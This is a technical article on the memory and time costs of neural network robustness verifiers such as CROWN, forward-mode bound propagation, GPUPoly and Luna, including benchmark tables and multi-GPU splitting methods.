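The first published tests of CROWN used small fully connected networks, where memory was not a problem. The widest layers had 2,048 neurons, and the matrix between two of them takes 17 MB. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues reported that CROWN used more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small convolutional network with four layers. Under the layer-product rule, one pair of dense matrices between two layers of about 39,000 neurons is enough to fill 12 GB, and a 32 × 32 layer reaches that size with 38 channels.

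Müller and colleagues reported a limit of about 170,000 neurons for standard GPU implementations in the same year. Their GPU had 16 GB of memory. The existing GPU version of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of their 16 test networks, so they left it out of the comparison.

The 170,000 figure is only a rough guide, because the total number of neurons doesn't determine the size of the largest matrix. A fully connected network with 170 layers of 1,000 neurons also has 170,000 neurons, but each matrix between its layers takes at most 4 MB. Most of the networks in that study were convolutional or residual (where some connections skip layers), with many neurons in each early layer.

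### Limits in 2026

GPUs now have more memory, and programs store the coefficients in less of it. The A100 tests by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues include full DeepPoly bounds on much larger networks. Their system, Scepter, works out in advance which coefficients can be nonzero and can process the rows in groups. The table gives the time per image, with one image in memory at a time. The first four networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and VGG-16 classifies ImageNet images.

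| Network | Neurons | auto_LiRPA | GPUPoly | Scepter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,796 | 1.5 s | 3.8 s | 0.6 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 15 s | 97 s | 8 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | not completed | 492 s | 45 s |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | not completed | not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | not completed | not completed | 909 s |

The published results mark a run as "not completed" whether it ran out of memory or exceeded the 1,000-second limit, but the times of completed runs suggest which happened. Scepter took 5.7 times as long on ResNet34 as on ResNet18. If auto_LiRPA slowed down by the same factor, it would need about 84 seconds on ResNet34, so it more likely ran out of memory. By the same reasoning, GPUPoly would need about 2,000 seconds on ResNet50, so it probably ran out of time.

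On an 80 GB GPU, auto_LiRPA's limit for residual networks of this type is between 558,080 and 967,680 neurons. The larger GPU would explain only part of the improvement since 2021. With dense matrices, five times the memory allows only √5, or about 2.2, times as many neurons in a network of the same shape, which would raise 170,000 to about 380,000. The library now stores convolutional coefficients as patches, which probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, although the test networks also differ in shape.

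With patches, a deeper network can also need more memory even if none of its layers is wider, because a patch grows with every convolution that the pass goes through. For example, ResNet34 can need more memory than ResNet18 because it has more layers, although the widest layers in both are the same size and the rule for dense matrices gives the same peak.

The verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and timed out on VGG-16. Its core library, auto_LiRPA, fit both networks in memory and computed CROWN-IBP bounds in 0.4 seconds for ResNet50 and 3 seconds for VGG-16.

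## Is it cheaper to propagate bounds forward from the input?

Forward mode often takes less computation than full CROWN, but still far more than IBP when every pixel of an image can change. It bounds each neuron with a lower and an upper linear function of the input, computing each layer's functions from those of the previous layer. A single sweep through the network bounds every neuron, so no hidden layer needs its own backward pass.

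### One sweep through the network

Let D be the number of input values that can change. The bounds on a layer's values z are

Lx + b_L ≤ z ≤ Ux + b_U,

where L and U each have one row per neuron and D columns. At the input, both are the identity matrix, because each input value bounds itself. If W⁺ contains the positive weights of the next linear layer and W⁻ the negative ones, the new coefficients are

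L′ = W⁺L + W⁻U  and  U′ = W⁺U + W⁻L.

The program updates the constants by the same rule and then adds the layer's bias. At a ReLU, it first concretizes both functions to get the neuron's range [l, u], which determines the two lines. For an unstable neuron, the program then multiplies the lower function by α, multiplies the upper function by u/(u − l), and adds the upper line's constant to the upper function. The same pass therefore produces the intermediate bounds.

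Each column of L and U passes through the layers much like a separate input. Xu and colleagues therefore give the time as O(Dc), where D is the number of input coordinates that can vary. The program needs to store only the matrices for the current and next layers, so peak memory is proportional to D times the width of the widest layer.

In a fully connected network, how much time forward mode saves depends on the input dimension. With m layers of n neurons and D input values, forward mode takes (m − 1)n²D multiplications for each side of the bounds. Full CROWN takes the same number to multiply by the first weight matrix at the end of its backward passes, plus ½(m − 1)(m − 2)n³ between the hidden layers. With five layers of 2,048 neurons and a CIFAR-10 image, these two terms are equal, so forward mode halves the work. With the same layers and the 150,528 input values of an ImageNet image,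 it saves only 2%. Convolutional networks gain more because their hidden layers have many more neurons than the image has input values.

### The same choice in automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation, the technique that deep learning software uses to compute exact derivatives, also has a forward and a reverse mode. The derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs form a product of matrices, one for each layer. Forward mode starts multiplying at the input and carries one column per input, while reverse mode starts at the output and carries one row per output.

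The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the time to compute all the derivatives of a function with D inputs and K outputs as c × D evaluations of the function in forward mode and c × K in reverse mode, where the constant c is below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. On a test function with 50 inputs and one output, forward mode took 7.7 times as long as evaluating the function, and reverse mode took 2.0 times as long. With a single input, forward mode was slightly faster than reverse mode. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends forward mode when there are more outputs than inputs, and reverse mode otherwise. Training uses reverse mode because it has one loss and a very large number of weights.

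The rule only partly applies to bounds. Reverse differentiation needs one ordinary forward pass to record each layer's values, but a backward bound pass needs intermediate bounds, and computing them takes most of full CROWN's time. Forward mode can therefore take less time than full CROWN even for a classifier with thousands of inputs and ten outputs.

The order of multiplication also generally changes the bounds, because the two modes choose a neuron's lines by the signs of different coefficients. Derivatives are the same in either mode, since grouping matrix products differently doesn't change the result.

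### Why forward bounds are looser

Subtracting the two update rules gives

U′ − L′ = |W|(U − L),

which is the rule that IBP uses for the radius of an interval. Forward mode thus keeps track of how neurons depend on the input, but it carries the gap between their lower and upper functions forward as IBP would. Errors from different neurons can add up but never cancel.

The gap is zero until the first ReLU with unstable neurons, so forward mode and full CROWN give the same bounds for the first two linear layers if they use the same lines to bound each ReLU. They can differ from the third layer onwards. In the worked example, both modes find the same linear bounds for q₁ and q₂, but their bounds differ at the output f = −2q₁⁺ + q₂⁺.

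For a lower bound on f, forward mode needs an upper bound on q₁⁺ and a lower bound on q₂⁺. The first is 0.4375 times the stored upper function of q₁, plus 15.75. The second is zero. The result is

f ≥ −4.083x₁ − 2.042x₂ − 41.708,

whose smallest value over the region is −56, no better than IBP. Backward mode gave −42. The stored upper function of q₁ uses the upper line of p₁⁺, while the stored lower function of q₂ uses its lower line. Backward mode adds the weights of the two paths first, so it needs only the upper line. On the other side of the interval, both modes give an upper bound of 24.3.

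### Stopping the backward pass early

Lyu and colleagues proposed relaxed CROWN, a family of methods between these two. To bound a layer, relaxed CROWN starts a backward pass, stops after v layers, and replaces the neurons it has reached with their stored linear bounds in terms of the input. Increasing v takes more time but lets more paths combine before the method chooses between lines.

On a five-layer network, full CROWN takes 10 steps, each moving coefficients back by one layer. Relaxed CROWN takes 4 steps with v = 1, 7 with v = 2 and 9 with v = 3. At v = 4 every pass reaches the first layer, so the method is the same as full CROWN. For a fixed v, the number of steps grows in proportion to the depth, while for full CROWN it grows with the square of the depth. A ten-layer network needs 9 steps with v = 1 and 45 with full CROWN.

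Lyu and colleagues call the case v = 1 Linear Bound Propagation (LBP), which is the same computation as forward mode. This case saves the most memory because a program can apply a layer's weights or filters directly to the stored coefficients. With v = 2 or more, the pass has to build coefficient matrices between hidden layers, and these matrices grow very large in convolutional networks.

LBP can also supply the intermediate bounds for a single backward pass from the output. Lyu and colleagues call this combination CROWN-LBP, and Xu and colleagues call it Forward+Backward. It requires about (D + K)c of computation for K outputs.

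### Which bounds are tighter

Lyu and colleagues proved an ordering of the five methods. Reading "≤" as "is never tighter than", it has two chains:

IBP ≤ LBP ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN

IBP ≤ CROWN-IBP ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN

The theorem holds only if the methods choose their lines with a strategy that Lyu and colleagues call tight. Under a tight strategy, the lower line never falls below the activation function's smallest output over the neuron's range, and the upper line never rises above its largest. Linear bounds then never allow a value that IBP would exclude. If the methods being compared use different intermediate bounds, a narrower range must also never give looser lines.

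For ReLU networks, giving every unstable neuron a lower line of slope 0 satisfies both requirements. The area rule does not satisfy them, which is why it could make the CROWN bound worse than IBP's in the worked example.

Neither LBP nor CROWN-IBP is always tighter. CROWN-IBP is tighter in the worked example, where it gives a lower bound of −42 and LBP gives −56. LBP is tighter in a network whose input x lies between −1 and 1, whose first two neurons both compute x + 1, and whose third neuron subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5. LBP cancels x and gets exactly 0.5 for the third neuron. IBP gives [−1.5, 2.5], so CROWN-IBP treats the neuron as unstable and bounds its ReLU output only within [0, 1.25].

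Adding a final backward pass to forward mode raised the share of sentences verified by about four percentage points in tests on a Transformer. Xu and colleagues tested a normally trained Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy, allowing an attacker to replace words with synonyms. With one replacement, IBP verified 0.6% of the test sentences, forward mode 60.6%, and forward mode followed by a backward pass 65.0%. With up to six replacements, they verified 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%. On an LSTM, an older type of language network, IBP again verified 0.6%, but both linear methods verified nothing. LSTMs multiply bounded quantities together and use curved activation functions, so the ordering of the methods for ReLU networks doesn't automatically apply to them.

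### Measured times on MNIST

Lyu and colleagues timed all five methods on the normally trained MNIST classifier for which they had found CROWN about 40 times slower than IBP:

| Method | Intermediate bounds | Final bounds | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals | Intervals | 0.006 s |
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals | One backward pass | 0.011 s |
| LBP | Forward sweep | Same forward sweep | 0.027 s |
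| CROWN-LBP | Forward sweep | One backward pass | 0.032 s |
| CROWN | One backward pass per layer | One backward pass | 0.25 s |

LBP took about a ninth as long as CROWN. A final backward pass added 0.005 seconds to either IBP or LBP. CROWN-LBP, which adds this pass to LBP, took 19% longer than LBP alone, and with suitable lines its bounds are never looser than LBP's, so there is little reason to stop at LBP when the network has only ten outputs.

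An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so LBP needs hundreds of times as much arithmetic as IBP, but it took only 4.5 times as long. As with full CROWN, the GPU does much of the extra arithmetic in parallel.

### When few inputs can change

Forward mode is most efficient when D is small. If an attacker can change only a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in a colour photograph, D is 75. A coefficient matrix for a layer of 3.2 million neurons then takes about 1 GB, even though the photograph has 150,528 input values. D can be small even if every pixel changes. If every pixel brightens by the same unknown amount, that amount is the only free variable, so the matrix has a single column.

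Forward mode also has an advantage when a network has many outputs, and Xu and colleagues suggest using it for generative models. For example, a network that turns 100 random numbers into a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 outputs. Forward mode can bound all of them with 100 columns, whereas the final backward pass alone would need 3,072 rows.

Forward mode also suits sentences in which only one or two words can change. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used it for the self-attention layers, where every position depends on every other position. A backward pass through these layers carries coefficients for all the positions, while a forward sweep needs columns only for the words that can change. For the other layers, they ran backward passes that stopped at the self-attention layer and used its stored bounds, much like relaxed CROWN. This reduced the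 computation in the backward process by a factor proportional to sentence length. The combination was much faster than a fully backward method and gave bounds nearly as tight, while forward mode throughout the network gave much looser bounds.

Long inputs can still cause problems when only one token (a word or part of a word) can change. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, tested auto_LiRPA's forward mode in this setting and found that it certified smaller changes than α-CROWN did. When the changed token was further from the end of the text, α-CROWN ran out of memory and forward mode gave numerically unreliable results.

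### When every pixel can change

The next table compares the methods when an attacker can change the whole image. Times are multiples of one ordinary pass through the same network, ignoring constant factors such as the factor of two for computing both lower and upper bounds. Memory is for one image and one dense set of bounds or coefficients at the widest layer, counting only the lower or upper bounds. The CIFAR-10 figures use ResNet18, with 558,080 neurons and 10 classes, and the ImageNet figures use VGG-16, with 13.6 million neurons and 1,000 classes.

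| Method | Time | CIFAR-10 time (D = 3,072) | CIFAR-10 memory | ImageNet time (D = 150,528) | ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | c | 1 | 0.3 MB | 1 | 13 MB |
| CROWN-IBP | Kc | 10 | 2.6 MB | 1,000 | 13 GB |
| LBP (forward mode) | Dc | 3,072 | 0.8 GB | 150,528 | 1.9 TB |
| CROWN-LBP | (D + K)c | 3,082 | 0.8 GB | 151,528 | 1.9 TB |
| Full CROWN | Nc | 558,080 | 17 GB | 13.6 million | 41 TB |

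At CIFAR-10 size, forward mode is a workable compromise for verification. The lower and upper matrices for two neighbouring layers take about 3.2 GB together, so they fit on the 12 GB GPU that was too small for full CROWN in Lyu and colleagues' tests. For training, Xu and colleagues chose CROWN-IBP because its time and memory depend on the number of outputs rather than the number of pixels.

At ImageNet size, bounding one photograph in forward mode takes about as much arithmetic as classifying 150,528 photographs. Storing the coefficients in a sparse format would take less than the 1.9 TB, because many of them are zero in the early layers.

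Dividing the work into smaller pieces is also harder in forward mode. The rows of a backward pass are independent, so a program can process them in groups. In forward mode, the program needs each neuron's range before it can propagate any column through the ReLU, and that range depends on all D of the neuron's coefficients.

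## Which work can be skipped or split without loosening the bounds?

Much of the arithmetic in full CROWN has no effect on the result. In a convolutional network, most coefficients are zero during the early steps of a backward pass, and many rows belong to neurons whose exact range never matters. A program can skip both and return the same bounds. It can also process the remaining rows in groups, which lowers peak memory but leaves the total work unchanged.

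GPUPoly uses all of these savings. How much they help depends largely on how many neurons are unstable, and therefore on the network's training.

### Zeros in convolutional layers

A neuron in a 3 × 3 convolutional layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of positions in the previous layer, across all channels. After one step back, its row has nonzero coefficients only for the neurons in that patch. Müller and colleagues use the term dependence set for the neurons that can appear in a row after a given number of steps. For convolutions, the set is always a square patch that includes every channel, so a program can work out its size in advance. If a patch has side W, moving it back through a convolution with filters of side f and stride s (the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs) gives a patch of side

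W′ = (W − 1)s + f.

The patch starts as a single neuron, with W = 1. Its position depends on the neuron's position and the strides of the layers it has passed through. A ReLU rescales each coefficient separately, so it doesn't change the patch's size or position.

In a pass through two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, between layers with 64 channels at 32 × 32, the patch grows from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 and then to 5 × 5. Each row then needs 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 coefficients instead of 65,536. At 4 bytes per coefficient, the matrix's 65,536 rows take 0.42 GB, compared with 17 GB under the layer-product rule that Lyu and colleagues give for dense storage.

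Time falls even more. In the second step, each of the row's 576 coefficients is multiplied by 576 filter weights, which takes about 332,000 multiplications, compared with 38 million for a full row. For all the rows and both bounds, the step takes about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 3.5 seconds at 25 billion operations per second. The earlier estimate for the same step with full rows was more than six minutes.

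GPUPoly stores each patch as a dense block of numbers and moves it back through a convolutional layer with a transposed convolution, the same operation that backpropagation uses. This keeps the arithmetic dense, which suits GPUs. In a residual network, where a layer can feed two branches, GPUPoly carries the row through each branch separately. It then aligns the two patches, which can differ in size, and adds their coefficients where the branches meet.

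The library auto_LiRPA applies the same idea under the name "patches". For each neuron, it stores a small block of coefficients and the stride and padding that locate the block in the layer. The project's change log, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, dates its memory-efficient GPU code for convolutional layers to 31 October 2020. Müller and colleagues wrote that implementations based on PyTorch could not exploit these zeros, but they probably tested a version from before that change.

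MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the settings of α,β-CROWN for MATLAB users, lists patches as the default for convolutions. The alternative, a full matrix, is slower but supports more architectures.

### How quickly the zeros run out

Each additional 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 adds two to the patch's side length. The next table continues the example through more layers of the same size, again for one image and one side of the bounds.

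| Convolutions passed | Patch | Coefficients per row | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 0.42 GB |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 5,184 | 1.4 GB |
| 8 | 17 × 17 | 18,496 | 4.8 GB |
| 16 | Whole image | 65,536 | 17 GB |

After 16 layers the patch is 33 positions wide, so it covers the whole 32 × 32 image and there is no longer any saving. Near the edges, part of the patch falls outside the image and some entries stay zero for more layers, but a program that uses the same block size for every row gains nothing from these zeros.

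Strided layers make the patch grow faster. With a stride of 2, the patch's side goes from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, so five layers are enough to cover a 32 × 32 image. But these layers also reduce the resolution, so the layer where the pass starts has far fewer neurons and the matrix has fewer rows.

A fully connected layer removes the zeros in one step, because each of its neurons depends on every neuron in the previous layer. Any pass that starts at or goes through such a layer has full rows from then on. This matters little in most image classifiers, since the fully connected layers come last and are small. A pass from 512 fully connected neurons to a layer of 65,536 neurons needs a matrix of only 134 MB.

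Patches help most with large images. Doubling the side length of the image quadruples the number of rows but leaves the size of a patch unchanged, so memory grows fourfold instead of sixteenfold. For the second layer of VGG-16 at ImageNet size, the dense coefficient matrix on the first layer would take 41 TB, while 3 × 3 patches take 7.4 GB. Deeper layers lose this advantage as their patches widen.

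### Neurons that are already stable

Full CROWN uses a hidden neuron's range only to choose the lines that bound its ReLU. For a stable neuron, the sign of the range determines those lines. If IBP shows that a neuron's input lies in [2, 9], a backward pass might narrow the range to [3, 7], but the ReLU passes the value on unchanged either way. The program can therefore keep the IBP interval and drop the neuron's row from the backward pass.

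The small network from the first section had one such neuron, q₂. IBP gave it the range [0, 32], which shows it is stable. The intermediate pass could therefore have carried a row for q₁ alone, and the final bounds would still have been [−42, 24.3].

Dropping rows cuts time and memory in proportion. In the formula O(Nc), N then counts only the neurons that IBP leaves unstable, plus the outputs. If one neuron in five is unstable, the intermediate passes need about a fifth of the time, and each of their matrices needs about a fifth of the memory. Time still grows cubically with width unless the unstable share falls as the layers get wider.

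This saving relies on ReLU being exactly linear on each side of zero. Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so a narrower range nearly always gives tighter lines, and every neuron needs its own row.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes Luna, a recent program that works this way. Luna first runs IBP through the whole network and sorts the neurons into stable and unstable. It then applies CROWN only to the unstable ones and keeps the interval bounds for the rest. It skips the CROWN pass from any layer with no unstable neurons, and from the first linear layer, where interval bounds are exact.

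Another of Luna's checks could loosen the bounds. When only linear layers lie between a layer and the input, Luna keeps the interval bounds, which the paper describes as exact. They are exact after a single linear layer, but two in a row can lose correlations, as in the x − x example. Most ReLU networks don't stack linear layers this way. Batch normalization doesn't loosen the bounds, because during verification it only shifts and rescales each neuron separately.

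Sorting neurons into stable and unstable also saves memory in α-CROWN. Luna creates alpha parameters only for unstable neurons, since a stable neuron has no slope to adjust. MathWorks lists sparse intermediate bounds and sparse alpha parameters as on by default in α,β-CROWN. Sparse intermediate bounds reduce the number of rows in the passes from hidden layers.

LeCates and Wu developed Luna and compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025. Both programs ran α-CROWN with 20 optimization steps and a 300-second limit. On 40 CPU cores, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On an NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB, both finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. For the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 13.3 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 25.4 seconds, and their average bound widths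 were the same.

These times don't show how much skipping stable neurons saves, because the programs differ in many other ways. Luna is written in C++ and starts in about half a second, while auto_LiRPA takes 4.8 seconds to start Python and its libraries. On the smaller benchmarks, start-up probably accounts for most of the gap.

### Stopping a pass early

IBP misses many stable neurons, especially in deep layers, where its intervals are wide. A backward pass often proves such a neuron stable long before reaching the input. GPUPoly checks for this during the pass and removes a neuron's row as soon as its range no longer extends to both sides of zero.

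The program gets a range partway through by concretizing the row over the layer it has reached, using the intervals already known for that layer's neurons. Suppose x in the earlier example is a hidden neuron deep in the network, so that two neurons both compute x + 1 and a third subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5. The third neuron looks unstable under IBP, but the two copies of x cancel after one step back and leave exactly 0.5, so its row doesn't need to continue through the layers below x.

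GPUPoly applies the rule in the following order:

1. It runs IBP once through the network to get a first range for every neuron.
2. At each ReLU layer, it builds a smaller coefficient matrix with rows only for the neurons that still look unstable.
3. It carries these rows back, concretizes them at regular points, and removes the rows of neurons that turn out to be stable.
4. It runs interval arithmetic forward again from the improved ranges, which can show that neurons in later layers are stable before their own pass begins.

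Removing rows on a GPU requires coordination because thousands of threads work at the same time. Each thread checks one row and writes 1 if the row must continue or 0 if it can stop. A running sum of these numbers determines each remaining row's position in the smaller matrix, and a list records which neuron each row belongs to.

Early termination is always meant to save time, and it can also reduce memory use. With patches, the blocks grow as the pass moves towards the input, so the blocks for rows that stop early never reach their largest size. If no row can stop early, the program does all the usual work, plus checks that add very little to it.

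CROWN concretizes only at the input, so the looser ranges of stable neurons can't affect its bounds. DeepPoly also computes a bound at every intermediate layer, using those ranges, and keeps the tightest bound, so a looser range could in principle weaken its result. Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly returns the same result as the original algorithm, and in their comparison GPUPoly verified as many images as DeepPoly on all six networks.

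### A few rows at a time

The remaining rows can be computed independently, so a program can propagate one group back to the input, store the resulting bounds, and reuse the memory for the next group. The dense 17 GB matrix from the convolutional example needs 1.1 GB at a time when it is split into 16 groups of 4,096 rows.

Processing a matrix's rows in groups lowers peak memory without reducing the number of operations. Very small groups can take longer, because the program has to read the weights again for each group and the GPU has fewer rows to process in parallel. GPUPoly uses groups when a matrix doesn't fit in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead spread each matrix over several GPUs.

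In α,β-CROWN, the setting is the batch size for "batched CROWN", named SolverCrownBatchSize in MATLAB. Its default is one billion (the MathWorks page prints 10⁹ as "109"). No ordinary layer has that many neurons, so the program processes all rows together unless the user sets a smaller number. A separate setting limits how many target classes α-CROWN handles at once, with a default of 32, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 32 groups for its 999 margins.

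Row groups help less when a program computes gradients through the intermediate bounds, because it must either keep the matrices from every group until it has computed the gradient or calculate them again.

Another setting saves memory but loosens the bounds. In α-CROWN, each row of the coefficient matrix can have its own slope for every unstable neuron it is propagated through, so these slopes, the alpha parameters, can take as much memory as the matrix itself. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes a switch that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, and recommends it for very large models, "at a cost of slightly looser bound".

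### GPUPoly's measurements

Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on 16 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the largest with almost a million neurons. They ran it on an NVIDIA V100 with 16 GB of memory and tried to verify only the images that each network classified correctly. For six of the networks, they also ran the CPU version of DeepPoly on a 14-core processor, using the first 500 test images.

Some of these networks were trained normally and others with DiffAI, a form of certified training, which tends to leave few neurons unstable. The table gives median times per image.

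| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
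| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The GPU and the dense storage speed up bound propagation for both kinds of network. The speedup is at least ten times larger for networks trained with DiffAI, and most of this extra speedup probably comes from rows that GPUPoly skips or stops early.

GPUPoly also verified many more images than CROWN-IBP on most networks. On the three networks with ordinary training, it verified 20,695 images in total, while CROWN-IBP verified none. The advantage nearly disappeared on some networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On one, GPUPoly verified 9,338 MNIST images and CROWN-IBP verified 9,332.

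### The million-neuron network

The best-known result is for ResNet34, a residual network with 34 layers and about 967,000 neurons, on which GPUPoly took a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image. This network was also trained with DiffAI. Müller and colleagues don't report how many of its neurons are unstable, only that the number is "relatively low" in networks trained to be provably robust.

Their other residual networks show how much this matters. Two were trained on adversarial examples found by a PGD attack, without optimizing any bounds. All tests used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

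| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified by GPUPoly | GPUPoly, median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

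The two versions of ResNet18 have the same number of neurons, but GPUPoly took about 23,000 times as long on the one trained with PGD. This was despite an ε about 16 times smaller, which normally makes the task easier by leaving fewer neurons unstable.

The times give a rough idea of how little work remained after DiffAI training. If an average row took equally long in both networks, 16.9 milliseconds would be enough for at most about 24 rows, out of some 558,000 neurons. Many more neurons may have looked unstable at first, because a row that stops after one or two steps takes very little time.

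The fast networks were also much less accurate. The ResNet34 classified 35.6% of the images correctly, and GPUPoly verified 22.9% of the 1,000 images. The PGD-trained ResNet18 classified 82.3% correctly.

On networks with certified training, GPUPoly stops most rows early for most images, but the other images can take orders of magnitude longer than the median. The average time over a whole test set can therefore be much higher than the median of 34.5 milliseconds. On networks with ordinary or PGD training, the times cluster around the median.

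## Do more GPUs remove the memory limit?

Extra GPUs raise the memory limit but don't remove it, and how much they help depends on what fills the memory. The usual approach, described in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.parallel.data_parallel*, divides the batch among the GPUs and copies the whole network to each one. According to auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, the CIFAR-10 training script uses several GPUs by default and will probably need a smaller batch on a single GPU. Dividing the batch doesn't help when the coefficient matrices for one image are too large for one GPU. The program then has to split the matrices themselves.

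In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin reported two ways to split bound propagation across GPUs, both adapted from the training of large models. They modified auto_LiRPA and ran it on two NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 48 GB each. They rejected a third method, which places different layers on different GPUs, because every backward pass goes through all the layers, so the GPUs would have to keep sending each other whole weight matrices. Sending the coefficient matrix instead would not help much, since it is as large as the weight matrix when the layers are fully connected and equally wide.

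### Splitting the weights and the coefficients

The first method, tensor parallelism, groups the layers into pairs. With two GPUs, each GPU holds the weights of half the neurons in the pair's first layer, along with the second-layer weights that multiply those neurons' outputs. During a backward pass, each GPU needs only the columns of the coefficient matrix that belong to its own neurons. It applies the ReLU lines to these columns and multiplies them by its share of the first layer's weights. The GPUs then add their results to get the coefficients on the pair's input, so they have to combine results only once per pair.

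Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the memory saving on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and a single output. The first weight matrix alone takes about 4 GB. With a batch of 2,048 inputs, CROWN's peak memory was 26,826 MB on one GPU and 13,513 MB on each of two, a reduction by a factor of 1.985. The factor is slightly below two because each GPU keeps a copy of the inputs and some other data.

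This network is a favourable case because, with one output and one hidden layer, each input needs only one row for each side of the bounds, and there is no matrix between hidden layers. Deeper networks also need intermediate bounds for the neurons inside each pair of split layers, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin call a sharded zone. Computing these bounds with CROWN would require the GPUs to communicate at every step of the extra backward passes, so their program uses IBP instead.

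The next table gives the largest difference between the split computation and ordinary CROWN. All the networks have 256 neurons per layer, and ε is 0.02.

| Network | Split zones | Difference in lower bounds | Difference in upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 256 × 2 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| PyTorch, 256 × 4 | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| VNN-COMP, 256 × 2 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| VNN-COMP, 256 × 4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
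| VNN-COMP, 256 × 6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

With one zone, its neurons are all in the first hidden layer, where interval bounds are exact, so the only differences come from rounding. With three zones, the bounds are still valid, but a lower bound that has dropped by hundreds will almost never prove that a margin is positive.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin expect that running CROWN across the zones, with carefully scheduled exchanges between the GPUs, could recover most of the tightness lost with tensor parallelism. They didn't build this version because their second method already gave exact results.

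The total memory needed grows with the square of the width, even if it is split perfectly across GPUs. Doubling the width therefore takes four times as many GPUs, and each one works twice as long because the arithmetic grows eightfold. For dense matrices between convolutional layers, doubling the side length of the image takes sixteen times as many GPUs. The 41 TB matrix between the first two layers of VGG-16 would fill more than 500 GPUs with 80 GB each, and it covers only one side of the bounds.

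### Splitting only the weights

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, leaves the coefficient matrices whole. Each GPU permanently stores an equal share of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange their shares so that each has the layer's complete weight matrix, and each GPU deletes the complete copy afterwards.

Each GPU then runs the full backward pass and does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so adding a second one saves no arithmetic. In eight test cases, the bounds matched those from a single GPU to the last bit.

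Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory on fully connected networks with 784 inputs:

| Layers | Width | Before computing bounds, one GPU | Each of two GPUs | Peak, one GPU | Each of two GPUs | Peak saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 2.3 GB | 0.4 GB | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 4 | 8,192 | 8.8 GB | 1.6 GB | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 8 | 4,096 | 9.7 GB | 0.9 GB | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

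At widths of 1,024 or less, peak memory hardly changed, because the cost of exchanging the weights cancelled the saving.

A first-order formula shows what to expect from more GPUs. The earlier estimate for one GPU was (d + C)h² numbers, with d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices in memory at once. With the weights split across P GPUs, each one needs

h²(d/P + 1 + C).

The term d/P is each GPU's share of the stored weights, and the 1 is the complete weight matrix of the current layer. Adding GPUs shrinks only d/P, so the saving can never exceed (d − 1)/(d + C).

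For example, take eight layers and four coefficient matrices, which allows for the old and new matrices on both sides of the bounds. The table gives the memory on each GPU as a multiple of h²:

| GPUs | Weights split | Saving | Weights and coefficients split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 25% | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 42% | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 54% | 0.75 |
| No limit | 5 | 58% | 0 |

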